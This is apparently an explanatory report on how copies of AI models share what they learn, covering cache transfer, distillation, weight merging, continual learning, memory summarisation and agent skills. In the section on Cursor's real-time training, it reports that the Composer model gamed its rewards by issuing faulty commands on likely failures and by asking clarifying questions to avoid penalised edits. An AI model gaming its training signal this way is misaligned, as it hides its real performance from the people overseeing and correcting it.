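Cache-to-Cache, an influential method from 2025, trains a larger network for each pair of models. According to *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026), both models read the same text, and the network combines their caches into a correction that it adds to the receiver's cache. The method doesn't help when the sender has read something the receiver hasn't. The network is also bulky, at 956 megabytes for two models with 1.1 billion weights in total.

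Rossi and colleagues' own method, Latent Cache Flow, passes the two caches through a much narrower channel. On four multiple-choice tests, the receiver alone averaged 23.6%, Cache-to-Cache raised this to 29.1%, and a 13-megabyte version of Latent Cache Flow reached 31.3%. A 107-megabyte version reached 32.9%, but an even larger version did worse.

Latent Cache Flow was then extended to instances that have read different things. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the evidence. The sender and the receiver each got a different five, including one of those two. With Latent Cache Flow, the receiver gave exactly the right answer 25.3% of the time, compared with 20.5% with the best text messages. It produced its first token after 48 milliseconds instead of 410 and finished its answer about 5.3 times sooner.

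The test used two copies of one very small model, with 0.6 billion weights, and it favoured the cache because Rossi and colleagues trained the channel, but not the text messages, on questions of the same kind. A receiver that read all ten paragraphs scored only 16.8%. Since the channel can't have supplied more evidence than those paragraphs, some of its advantage probably came from learning how to answer this type of question. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects.

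In *Swarm Telepathy*, Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues (2026) translate caches between model families from different companies. These models split text into tokens differently, so the translator aligns the tokens by their character positions in the text. It then predicts the cache that the receiver would have produced by reading the text. In tests on ten pairs of models and 17 benchmarks, the receiver in every pair kept at least 92% of its usual score on average, and it did better than usual when the sender was the larger model. *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also describes a cross-family translator.

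A translated cache can also convey abilities the receiver lacks. Llama 3 8B scored 51.2% on an exam in Chinese by itself, and 65.1% when Qwen3-4B read the questions and passed on its cache. Qwen3-4B scores 69.7% by itself. In another test, a model that could see pictures wrote a short caption for each one. A text-only model answered 21.1% of questions about the pictures correctly when it read the captions, and 41.6% when it received the translated cache of the same captions, because the sender had computed that cache with the picture in view.

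### Is a cache better than a well-written message?

Alabdulkareem and colleagues found the largest advantage over text. They had a sender read a document and pass on either a written summary or a translated cache compressed to about the same number of tokens. Receivers averaged 38% to 43% with summaries and 56% to 62% with caches, depending on the pair. But the sender wrote its summary without knowing what the receiver would have to answer. Longer summaries helped, cutting the gap for one pair from 19 points to 11. Receivers also did about as well reading the whole document as using a full translated cache. The experiment therefore shows that a cache beats a short summary written without knowing the questions, but it provides little evidence about text that includes what the receiver needs.

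LatentMAS is a fairer comparison in this respect, since every instance knew the question and could write at length. Its average advantage was under 5%. Chen and colleagues found a more consistent benefit. When both models could see the question, translated caches beat text for all six pairs of Qwen3 models on three benchmarks, which the researchers had also used to train the translator. When only the sender could see the question, translated caches beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 comparisons.

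They also measured how much of the cache the receiver needs, using two copies of Qwen3-4B. When the receiver was also given the question, it scored 88.3% on school mathematics with 10 of the cache's 288 parts and 91.7% with all of them. Without the question, its accuracy stayed low even with 150 parts. A cache can therefore be cut drastically when it adds to what the receiver already has, but not when it has to replace that information.

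The evidence that caches beat text is strongest for speed. Caches also beat text on accuracy in many of these tests, but none compares a cache with a strong model that has information about what the receiver needs and can answer follow-up questions. Liu warns against ranking methods by figures from different papers, because the models, hardware and text baselines differ.

*Swarm Telepathy* needs a separate translator for each direction between each pair of models, so ten models would need 90. Quality also falls when a cache passes through several handovers, and people can't read a cache to check what it contains.

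### Distillation

Distillation works between models that are too different to share caches, and even when the sender's owner keeps its weights secret. An operator gives the sender, called the teacher, a large set of prompts and trains the receiver, called the student, to reproduce its outputs. The student can learn from the teacher's text alone. If both use the same vocabulary and the operator can see the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn from those as well. Training then tries to reduce a measure of disagreement, added up over all possible next tokens:

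loss = Σ *p*(teacher) × log [*p*(teacher) / *p*(student)]

The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Suppose the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" at 95% and "Sydney" at 4%. The student learns the right answer, and also that Sydney is a much more likely mistake than Oslo.

What the student learns depends heavily on the training prompts. If none of them concerns tax law, much of the teacher's knowledge of the subject may not transfer. A smaller student may be unable to match the teacher even on the training prompts, and a student that does may still differ on others. Distillation can also transfer unintended traits.

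Training a student model to mimic another is the kind of learning Hinton called slow and painful, and it takes far more computation than copying a file. But what the student learns stays in its weights, whereas a cache helps only with the task at hand. After training, an operator can copy the student as exactly as any other model.

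## Can what separate copies have learned be merged into one model?

Merging fits what several models have learned into a single set of weights, whereas copying a file, handing over a cache and distilling a model all pass knowledge from one model to another. How well merging works depends mostly on how far the copies have diverged. Copies that combine their changes throughout training lose little or nothing, but copies that train alone on different subjects and combine only at the end usually lose part of what each learned.

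### Averaging at every step

Hinton's argument about copies that pool what they learn is based on a method called data-parallel training. At each step, every copy computes a gradient from a different share of a batch of text, and the copies then average their gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers showing, for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight rose slightly.

The averaging is exact, because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average error. If *L*ᵢ is the error of copy *i* on its share of the batch, then for *M* copies:

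(∇*L*₁ + ∇*L*₂ + … + ∇*L*ₘ) / *M* = ∇[(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₘ) / *M*]

Apart from rounding, the copies make the same change that one processor would make after working through the whole batch. They finish sooner, but they never learn different things that need to be merged.

However, adding copies helps less and less. A batch is a sample of the training text, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient for all the text. If the estimate from one copy has variance σ², the average from *M* copies has variance σ²/*M*. Ten copies remove 90% of the variance, and ten more remove only another 5%. By then the direction is nearly right, and learning much more requires taking a step and measuring the gradient again from the new position. Copies can't take those steps in parallel. With a fixed amount of text, doubling the batch also halves the number of steps.

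Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how batch size affects data-parallel training in models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights. Training quickly got worse when the batch exceeded its best size. That best size grew roughly as *N*^0.281, where *N* is the number of weights, so it was only about 1.9 times as large for a model with ten times as many weights.

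### Averaging less often

Data-parallel training needs a very fast network, since the copies exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo, a method from 2023 whose name stands for Distributed Low-Communication, lets them work alone for longer. It repeats four steps:

1. Every copy starts from the same weights *w* and receives its own share of the text.
2. Each copy trains by itself for *H* steps (30 in most of Charles and colleagues' experiments) and arrives at its own weights *w*ᵢ.
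3. Each copy works out how far it has moved, *w*ᵢ − *w*, and the system averages these differences.
4. The system moves the shared weights in the direction of the average, adding some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends the result to every copy.

The copies now compute their gradients from different positions, so the average is no longer exact. The momentum in the last step helps make up for this. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested DiLoCo on a model with 512 million weights. Removing the momentum raised the loss (a measure of error in predicting unseen text) from 2.76 to 2.87.

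The table shows how DiLoCo's loss in Charles and colleagues' experiments differed from that of data-parallel training on the same total amount of text. A plus sign means DiLoCo did worse.

| Weights in the model | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

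Splitting the work among more copies lowers quality somewhat, but less so in larger models. According to the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted to data-parallel training, a 3.9% higher loss is equivalent to training a model about a third smaller, and a 1.1% higher loss is equivalent to training one about a tenth smaller.

DiLoCo also works with a single copy, which has nothing to merge but still gets the extra momentum. A single copy did at least as well as two at every model size, so the small advantage of two copies in the larger models doesn't show that splitting helped.

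Charles and colleagues also varied the number of steps between averages from 1 to 300. Averaging after every step worked worst. Among the longer gaps, loss rose with the length of the gap, but less so in larger models. Averaging less often also greatly reduces communication. In a simulation of training a model with 10 billion weights, data-parallel training needed a network of about 105 gigabits per second to keep the processors computing half the time, while DiLoCo needed 1.4 if the copies averaged every 100 steps.

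Sarfi and colleagues cut communication further with a method called SparseLoCo. In one test, each copy sent only the largest 3% of its changes, heavily rounded, and carried most of the remainder over to its next update. With eight copies averaging every 15 steps, the loss was 2.70, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for data-parallel training. Each copy sent about 2.8 gigabytes in total, while data-parallel training sent about 2.5 terabytes. To explain why sending less gave a better model than DiLoCo, Sarfi and colleagues suggest that the largest changes matter most and that leaving out the rest reduces interference between copies.

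Adding copies still made the results somewhat worse. When the copies averaged every 50 steps, SparseLoCo's best loss rose from 2.78 with eight copies to 2.80 with 16 and 2.88 with 32, while DiLoCo's rose from 2.81 to 2.87 and 2.93. SparseLoCo has also worked at a much larger scale, training a model with 72 billion weights over the internet, although an exact comparison with conventional training was too expensive.

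Both methods make fast copies wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. A central program collects weights from whichever copies are ready, gives more influence to those that have processed more text, and lets the others catch up later. Eight copies trained this way matched data-parallel training on benchmarks for models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for data-parallel training.

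The copies can't become completely independent, though. When the copies ran on chips of different speeds, merging as soon as one was ready gave an average score of 25.7 on tasks involving images, compared with 37.6 when the program waited for all eight. Waiting briefly for slower copies raised the score to 37.0.

Two features of all these experiments make merging easier. The copies return to shared weights after at most a few hundred steps. They also read different samples of the same mixture of text, so they mostly learn the same things.

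### Merging finished specialists

A company that has fine-tuned copies of a model for different trades has neither advantage. Each specialist has trained alone, perhaps for thousands of steps, on material the others never saw. Methods for merging them usually start from the task vector, which is the specialist's weights minus the weights of the original model:

*v*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ − *w*₀

The simplest merge adds the average of *k* task vectors to the original:

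*w*(merged) = *w*₀ + (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ) / *k*

Other methods process the vectors first or combine them differently. Task arithmetic adds the vectors and multiplies the sum by a number the developer tunes. TIES drops the smallest changes and, where specialists moved a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total change. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

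Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how much each additional specialist helps. They used models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and trained nine specialists from each, in algebra, analysis, geometry, discrete mathematics, number theory, programming, chemistry, physics and biology. They merged different combinations by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, producing 10,866 merged models. A single formula fitted the average loss closely:

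E[*L*] = *L*∞(*N*) + *A*(*N*) / (*k* + *b*)

Here *N* is the number of weights in the model, *k* is the number of specialists, and *b* is a small correction. The first term, *L*∞, is a floor that no number of specialists can get below. The second term shrinks as the number of specialists grows. Larger models have a lower floor and usually a somewhat smaller second term.

If *b* is zero, the tail is *A* with one specialist, *A*/5 with five and *A*/9 with nine. Five specialists therefore remove 80% of the tail and nine remove 89%, so going from five to nine adds little. In the measurements, five specialists gave 85% of the improvement from all nine, and six gave 90%. The formula with *b* = 0 predicts 90% and 94%, so it took slightly more specialists than predicted to reach a given share of the improvement.

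Benchmark scores levelled off even sooner, after about three specialists in the examples that Wang and colleagues highlight. The choice of merging method also mattered less as the number of specialists grew. With eight specialists and 32 billion weights, the four methods differed in loss by no more than about 2%.

### What averaging leaves out

The formula follows from what happens when anyone averages random quantities. Wang and colleagues treat the task vectors as random draws with mean μ and covariance Σ, a measure of how much they vary. An average of *k* vectors has the same mean, but its covariance is only Σ/*k*. Near the original weights, a quadratic curve approximates the loss after a change Δ:

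*L*(*w*₀ + Δ) ≈ *L*(*w*₀) + *g* · Δ + ½ Δᵀ*H*Δ

where *g* is the slope and *H* the curvature. Putting in the average task vector for Δ, and taking the expected value, gives:

E[*L*] ≈ [*L*(*w*₀) + *g* · μ + ½ μᵀ*H*μ] + Tr(*H*Σ) / (2*k*)

The part in square brackets is the floor, which is approximately the loss of a model that has moved by exactly the mean update, μ. The last term is the extra loss from averaging only a few specialists, whose average may differ from μ. The sum Tr(*H*Σ) is large when the specialists' updates differ in weights to which the loss is sensitive. Adding specialists shrinks the extra loss by bringing the merged model closer to the mean update, but it does not lower the floor.

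Averaging the updates may lose some of what each specialist can do. Suppose doing algebra well requires raising one weight by 9, and only one of the nine specialists has made that change. Averaging raises the weight by 1, so the merged model gets a ninth of the change. If all nine specialists had raised it by 9, the merged model would keep the whole change. Equal averaging thus preserves what all the specialists learned but dilutes what only one of them learned. Adding the updates without dividing would keep the algebra change in full, but it would make a change shared by all nine specialists nine times too large.

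In the falling curves, the algebra loss at *k* = 1 is an average over all nine specialists, eight of which trained on something else. A merged model can easily beat that average and still be worse at algebra than the algebra specialist.

### Longer training can make merging worse

In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image model separately on eight classification tasks and compared the resulting specialists with models made by merging them. After 2,048 steps, the specialists averaged 90.0% on their own tasks. The best merged model averaged 84.6% across the eight and was made from specialists trained for only 512 steps.

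Longer training harmed merging more in their language tests. They fine-tuned a small model, T5-Base, on seven tasks, including answering questions and recognising paraphrases, and merged the specialists at different stages. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the specialists' average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.9%. The merged models' accuracy fell by at least 2.4 percentage points under every method except plain averaging, which reached only 65.2% at best. Task arithmetic lost 3.7 points, TIES 4.5 and DARE 4.6.

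Horoi and colleagues trace the decline to memorisation. They rated the difficulty of each training example by how far the model's predicted probabilities were from the correct answer. Late in training, the models learned mostly from a small number of difficult examples, which often have unusual features or wrong labels. The weight changes that fit these examples interfered with the weight changes from other specialists. The merged models still got most of the easy examples right but had forgotten most of the hard ones. Stopping training early, at a point that depended on the task, gave better merged models.

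Tacit expertise may be hard to merge, because what only an expert knows is often an unusual detail, such as the position of the capacitor in a TEA laser, and merging seems especially likely to lose such details. This loss may be smaller in the largest current models. The T5 models that Horoi and colleagues tested had at most 3 billion weights, and Wang and colleagues found that larger models merge more easily.

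### Forgetting

A developer could avoid merging by teaching one model each subject in turn, but the model may then lose the earlier subjects, which is called catastrophic forgetting. While a model trains on chemistry, the gradient reflects only its errors in chemistry, so training will change a weight to improve the model's chemistry even if the change ruins its algebra. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and that modern language models still have the problem.

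Continual learning means updating a model's weights from new experience without losing what it already knows. One partial solution is to mix old material with the new, so that the gradient reflects errors in both. Another is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer has a matrix of weights *W*, LoRA uses:

*W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

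*B* and *A* are two thin matrices, *r* is their shared width and α is a scaling factor. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with *r* = 8 trains only 65,536. An operator can also remove the addition at any time. But if every trade has its own addition, the knowledge stays in separate pieces. Horoi and colleagues found that long training harmed merges of LoRA specialists even more than merges of fully fine-tuned ones.

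Newer designs build continual learning into the model itself. Google's Titans places a small memory module beside a frozen main model, and the module updates its own weights when the input is surprising. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, uses some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had no more than 1.3 billion weights and the tests didn't cover learning new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, however, argues that recent research may have brought weight-based continual learning closer than most people assume.

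### Do models learn from use after release?

Copies of a model generally don't learn from their conversations while people are using them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the normal sequence for a leading model, in which the developer trains it, freezes the weights, tests it and releases it. The developer may later use feedback from conversations to train a new version.

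Freezing the weights keeps a model's test results valid. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning after release is the loss of certification, not the computing time. Every benchmark report and safety review applies to one exact set of weights, so an update makes them out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, so further learning could erase it.

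Some companies have made the cycle of training and release very short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor updates Composer, its AI model for programming. In a cycle that takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, and tests the new version before releasing it. Cursor reports that, in tests on live users, this training made Composer 1.5's code changes 2.28% more likely to survive in the user's project and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

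Composer also learned some unwanted behaviors. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued a faulty command, so the model learned to avoid penalties by issuing faulty commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the rewards in both cases.

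Tab, an earlier Cursor model that suggests code as the user types, learned in a similar way. Cursor reports that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

These systems combine experience from many instances by pooling the data rather than merging separately trained weights. They also seem better suited to improving general habits than to spreading one instance's discovery. Jackson and colleagues say the rewards are noisy and training needs large batches to make progress, so a fact that came up in a single session would probably have little effect on the model.

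For a particular workplace, keeping records in context may be more effective than updating weights. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 9 billion weights 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing one code repository or repairing queries to one database. They scored each task before the model could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time without learning and 49.4% with records of its earlier attempts in its context. Weight updates alone produced a smaller gain.

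The best result, 51.6%, came from using both records and weight updates. The weight updates used GRPO, which has the model attempt a task several times (16 in this study) and reinforces the attempts that beat the average. With records alone, the model spent less time looking things up, but it often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its work. Adding GRPO restored some of those checks. Another weight-update method, in which the model learned from its own predictions after seeing feedback, had mixed effects.

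Each setting had only 21 to 44 tasks, so the study can't show which approach would perform best over months of work. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an experiment on following instructions in which weight updates worked better than learning in context.

### Passing experience to the next model

Perhaps none of this matters much, because knowledge can accumulate without any individual learning forever. People forget and die, but each generation teaches the next. An AI company could have a million instances work for a week and put what they found into the training data for its next model. This wouldn't require any instance to keep learning or anyone to merge weights.

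This is largely right as an account of how a line of models can improve. Training one model on all the data at once avoids the dilution that comes from averaging finished specialists, because each update draws on many subjects. It also avoids much of the forgetting, as long as old material stays in the training data. However, it takes more computation than merging. Wang and colleagues found that merging came close to joint training on all subjects while using negligible processor time.

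The next model can also start from an existing one. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's improvements came from further training of that base.

The company would have to choose carefully what to pass on. Suppose it simply trained a model on random samples of the model's own writing, produced without any new information. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model writes text *x*, the average push on the weights is:

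Σ *p*(*x*) ∇log *p*(*x*) = Σ ∇*p*(*x*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*x*) = ∇1 = 0

When a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, the updates cancel out on average, because the samples contain nothing that the model lacked. Useful learning requires another source of information, such as a document the instance read, an experiment, a user's correction, or a test that separates good attempts from bad ones. If the test accepts a mistake, training makes the model more likely to repeat it, and later models may build on it.

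The amount of material is also a problem. An instance that processes 50 tokens per second gets through about 30 million in a week, so a million instances would get through 30 trillion. That is 30 times as much text as Douillard and colleagues used to train their model with 5 billion weights. If each instance instead wrote a 1,000-token report every day, they would produce a manageable 7 billion tokens a week, but anything left out of the reports would be lost. The merged model might not learn a discovery that appeared in only one report, so the company would probably have to restate it in many forms.

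Retraining also delays the sharing of discoveries. Cursor can finish a cycle in five hours partly because its users typically respond to a suggested edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to arrive less often as AI systems take on longer jobs. If a company gathered experience for a month and needed another month to train and test the new model, a discovery would take between one and two months to reach the weights of every instance. That is much faster than educating a generation of people, but slow for instances that may need the answer the same afternoon. Until the new model arrives, they can use the discovery only if it is in a written record that later instances can read, which is the practical substitute for new weights in *Prosaic Continual Learning*.

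## How much of a shared record can one instance use?

Even a perfectly copied record does nothing until an instance finds it, loads it into its context window, notices the relevant lines and works out how they apply to the task. If each of these four steps succeeded 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones had, the instance would make good use of the record in only about two-thirds of cases:

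0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

### What fits in the window

DeepSeek designed its V4 models, released in 2026, for contexts of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, and other leading developers offer context windows of similar size. An instance working at 50 tokens per second would fill that window in under six hours. If a million instances each wrote one 1,000-token report a day, a single day's reports would fill a thousand such windows. Instances run out of room for what others know, much as Mesoudi's simulated people ran out of effort to learn it, so something has to choose what each instance reads.

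Text that fits in the window may still have little influence on the answer. *Context engineering* is the practice of deciding what information reaches a model, in what form and when. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) describes part of it as managing an attention budget, because a model attends well to only a limited amount of text. The attention formula suggests one reason. The weights that a model gives to earlier tokens add up to one, so every extra token competes for a share. Suppose that one relevant token matches the query better than *n* − 1 irrelevant ones, and that its score (*q* · *k* / √*d*) is 7 points higher than each of theirs. Its share of the attention is then:

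*a* = *e*⁷ / (*e*⁷ + *n* − 1)

This comes to 52% among 1,000 tokens but only 0.1% among a million. To get half the attention in the longer text, the relevant token would need a lead of about 14 points. Real models compute attention many times in every layer, and training can teach them to produce bigger leads, so they don't decline this steeply. But the calculation shows how length can hurt even when the extra text is harmless in itself.

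In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found that models made more errors when they edited longer documents and when the context window also contained related but unneeded files. Both effects grew over a long series of edits, so a short test would underestimate them.

In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared selected memories with complete ones, using the model Qwen 3.6-27B. One test, MemoryCode, checks whether a model writing code remembers rules that a user set in earlier sessions, which also contain plenty of irrelevant talk. Selected memories did far better than the raw history, but a full list of the user's rules, extracted from that history, scored 3.2 points higher than the selected memories on a 100-point scale. In a second test, with tasks such as arranging deliveries and travel, the complete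 raw history beat the selected memories. More text seems to help when most of it is relevant and the selection might have missed something.

Developers have several ways to save room in an AI agent's context. An agent here is an instance that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents as their contexts grow, covers pruning old text by fixed rules, telling the model how much space remains, and letting it keep notes in files. The model can also write a program that calls the tools and returns only the final result. For example, to find one error in a log of 10,000 lines, the program could read the log and return only three lines to the model.

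### What rewriting loses

When a record outgrows the context window, a common solution is to have a model summarise it. This brings back the losses that exact copying avoids, because the next instance receives only the summary and may later summarise it again.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, report an extreme case from AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps such as email. An agent kept notes on what it had learned, and the model rewrote all the notes at every step. By step 60 they had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At step 61 the model cut them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. This single case doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

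Notes can also deteriorate gradually. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) finds that small errors of abstraction compound when each update rewrites the result of earlier ones. In one comparison, a memory that a model kept rewriting in place scored 43.2, while the raw records scored 76.6. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the problems its memory came from.

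Laban and colleagues measured this kind of loss across 52 fields of work, from accounting to crystallography. They gave a model a real document of a few thousand tokens and a reversible edit to make. For example, the model split an accounting ledger into files by expense type, and a fresh session of the same model then merged the files back into one ledger in date order. Perfect editing would restore the original document. Programs written for each field compared the meaning of the result with that of the original, so changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms didn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowered it a lot.

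Each document went through ten round trips, or 20 edits. The table shows how much of the original the three best models preserved, as a score out of 100. The last column shows what would have remained if every round trip had lost the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits, at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
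| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |

The loss slows down, unlike in the toy model of human culture, where every generation loses the same fraction. Perhaps the most fragile details are lost first. Also, most documents came with fewer than ten edits, so the test repeats some, and a model may do less new damage when it repeats an edit.

On average across all 19 models, half of the content was missing or wrong after 20 edits. The exception was Python code, which 17 models preserved essentially intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 19, scored at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. Giving models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code made the results slightly worse, and GPT 5.4 dropped to 68.3. Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to the tools, which made the models read two to five times as much text.

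The exact rates will soon be out of date, because newer models have replaced these three and better tools might let a model change a single line without regenerating the whole file. Every edit in the test also reorganises the document, which makes the test harsher than ordinary note-keeping and most relevant to shared records that instances keep restructuring.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to store notes as separate numbered entries. The model proposes additions or changes to particular entries, and ordinary code applies them, leaving the other entries unchanged. The code also removes near-duplicates. Zhang and colleagues report average gains of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks over other ways of improving a model's context.

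It would be a mistake to conclude that instances should never condense anything. Hu and colleagues compared a shared memory that only added new entries with one that could also replace and remove them. On three sets of coding tasks, the add-only memory grew to between 462 and 493 entries and scored 65.7 on average. The edited memory kept between 1 and 40 entries and scored 69.3. An agent could retrieve only five entries at a time, so near-duplicates in the larger memory may have crowded out more useful advice. (The add-only version also wrote new entries without seeing the existing ones, which may explain some of the gap.)

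*Use and Disuse* (2026) describes some memories that condensed well in a simulated household where agents find and move objects. A note about using a desk lamp began as a single operation and became a general method after later episodes confirmed it with other kinds of object. Meanwhile, the details of an ordinary errand with a remote control faded and then disappeared. Another note improved with new evidence. The agent had twice run out of moves while looking for an apple and a potato, and after finding such objects in later episodes, it attributed the early failures to the number of moves a search takes.

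In both successful examples, new evidence kept entering the memory and could correct it. Rewriting is riskier when a model has only its previous summary to work from. Storage is cheap, so an operator can also keep the raw records and let an instance check them when a summary looks doubtful.

### Finding the right skill

Instances also share skills, which are stored procedures they can load and follow. A skill is typically a folder with a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gathered about two million skills from public sources. An instance couldn't load them all, so it has to search, usually by comparing short descriptions of the skills with the task.

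*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested how much this matters by making the search harder in stages. First, researchers placed suitable skills in the agent's workspace and told it to load all of them. Next, they let the agent decide which to load, and then they mixed in distracting skills from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially over these three stages, although the suitable skills were present in all of them.

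Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, varied the size of the pool directly. For each task they mixed the skills known to suit it with unrelated or similar-looking ones, making pools of 5 to 100. They ran three separate tests:

- A search program ranked the skills by how closely their descriptions matched the task. Its first choice was right 88.3% of the time in pools of 5 and 76.9% in pools of 100.
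- An agent read the descriptions and picked the skills it thought useful, without doing the task. The proportion of its picks that were right fell from 70.0% to 63.7%.
- An agent did the task with the whole pool available. Of the skills it actually opened or used, 29.6% were right in pools of 5 and only 3.3% in pools of 100.

Despite the last figure, task success hardly changed, at 36.4% with the smallest pools and 39.3% with the largest. Agents facing a big pool tended to open many skills, usually including a right one. An agent that opens 30 skills, one of them right, has a precision of only 3.3% but still has the instructions it needs. Some of the other skills may also have helped, since skills for related tasks often share steps.

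Similarity between skills reduced the search program's accuracy more than the number of skills did. In pools of 5, its first choice was right 97.7% of the time when the other skills were random, but 70.5% when they resembled the right one. With 100 similar skills, accuracy fell to 53.4%. This is a problem for a population of identical instances, which would probably write many slightly different skills for the same job.

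Jiang and colleagues tested pools of at most 100 skills, so their results don't show that agents would cope equally well with thousands. Opening many skills also takes time and fills the context window.

### Which skills help

Li, Liu and colleagues built SkillsBench to measure whether skills are worth having. Its 87 tasks cover eight fields, and most of the tasks would take a human specialist one to four hours. People wrote the skills from general expertise, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a task. The researchers then ran 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds it the results.

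Human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7, perhaps because models had already learned more of the relevant methods in training. Short skills with at most three modules worked better than exhaustive ones. With the same skills, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 61.2% of tasks in one harness and 53.1% in another.

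The researchers also had three of the combinations write their own skills before attempting each task. All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, although human-written skills had raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. In some cases the agent never found the skill it had written. In others, writing the skill took effort away from the task, or the agent confidently wrote a skill that was wrong.

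This result shows little about skills that agents write after days of work. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents in the test wrote each skill after seeing the task and used it immediately. They had no experience to record and could only write down what they already believed.

Jiang and colleagues did test skills based on experience. They had agents attempt each task several times, turned five of the attempts into a skill, and gave the skill to an agent doing the same task. They also tried giving the agent a cleaned-up record of those attempts, which they call workflow memory. The table shows how often the Codex agent succeeded on a set of command-line tasks.

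| What the agent received | From five successes | From five failures |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 75.5% | 51.6% |
| Workflow memory | 44.5% | 28.4% |
| No record of earlier attempts | 59.4% | 59.4% |

Here an AI-written skill helped a lot if it came from successful attempts and did harm if it came only from failures. Skills also worked better when their writer knew which attempts had succeeded. With skills made from three successes and two failures, another agent, Gemini CLI, succeeded 74.6% of the time if the writer knew which were which and 40.0% if it didn't.

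Across all the experiments, which included many skills made from poor attempts, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with skills, 55.9% with workflow memory and 59.1% with neither. The records of earlier attempts contained the same experience as the skills but were full of dead ends, and agents that received them ran out of time more than twice as often.

To find out why skills help, Jiang and colleagues compared matched runs with and without them. In 65.7% of the runs with skills, the skill gave the agent a workable procedure, such as the order of the steps or what to check. It supplied a missing fact in only 4.5%. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, but mistakes in the underlying algorithm barely declined. Skills also introduced a new kind of failure. In 10% of runs, the agent ignored the skill's guidance or applied it wrongly.

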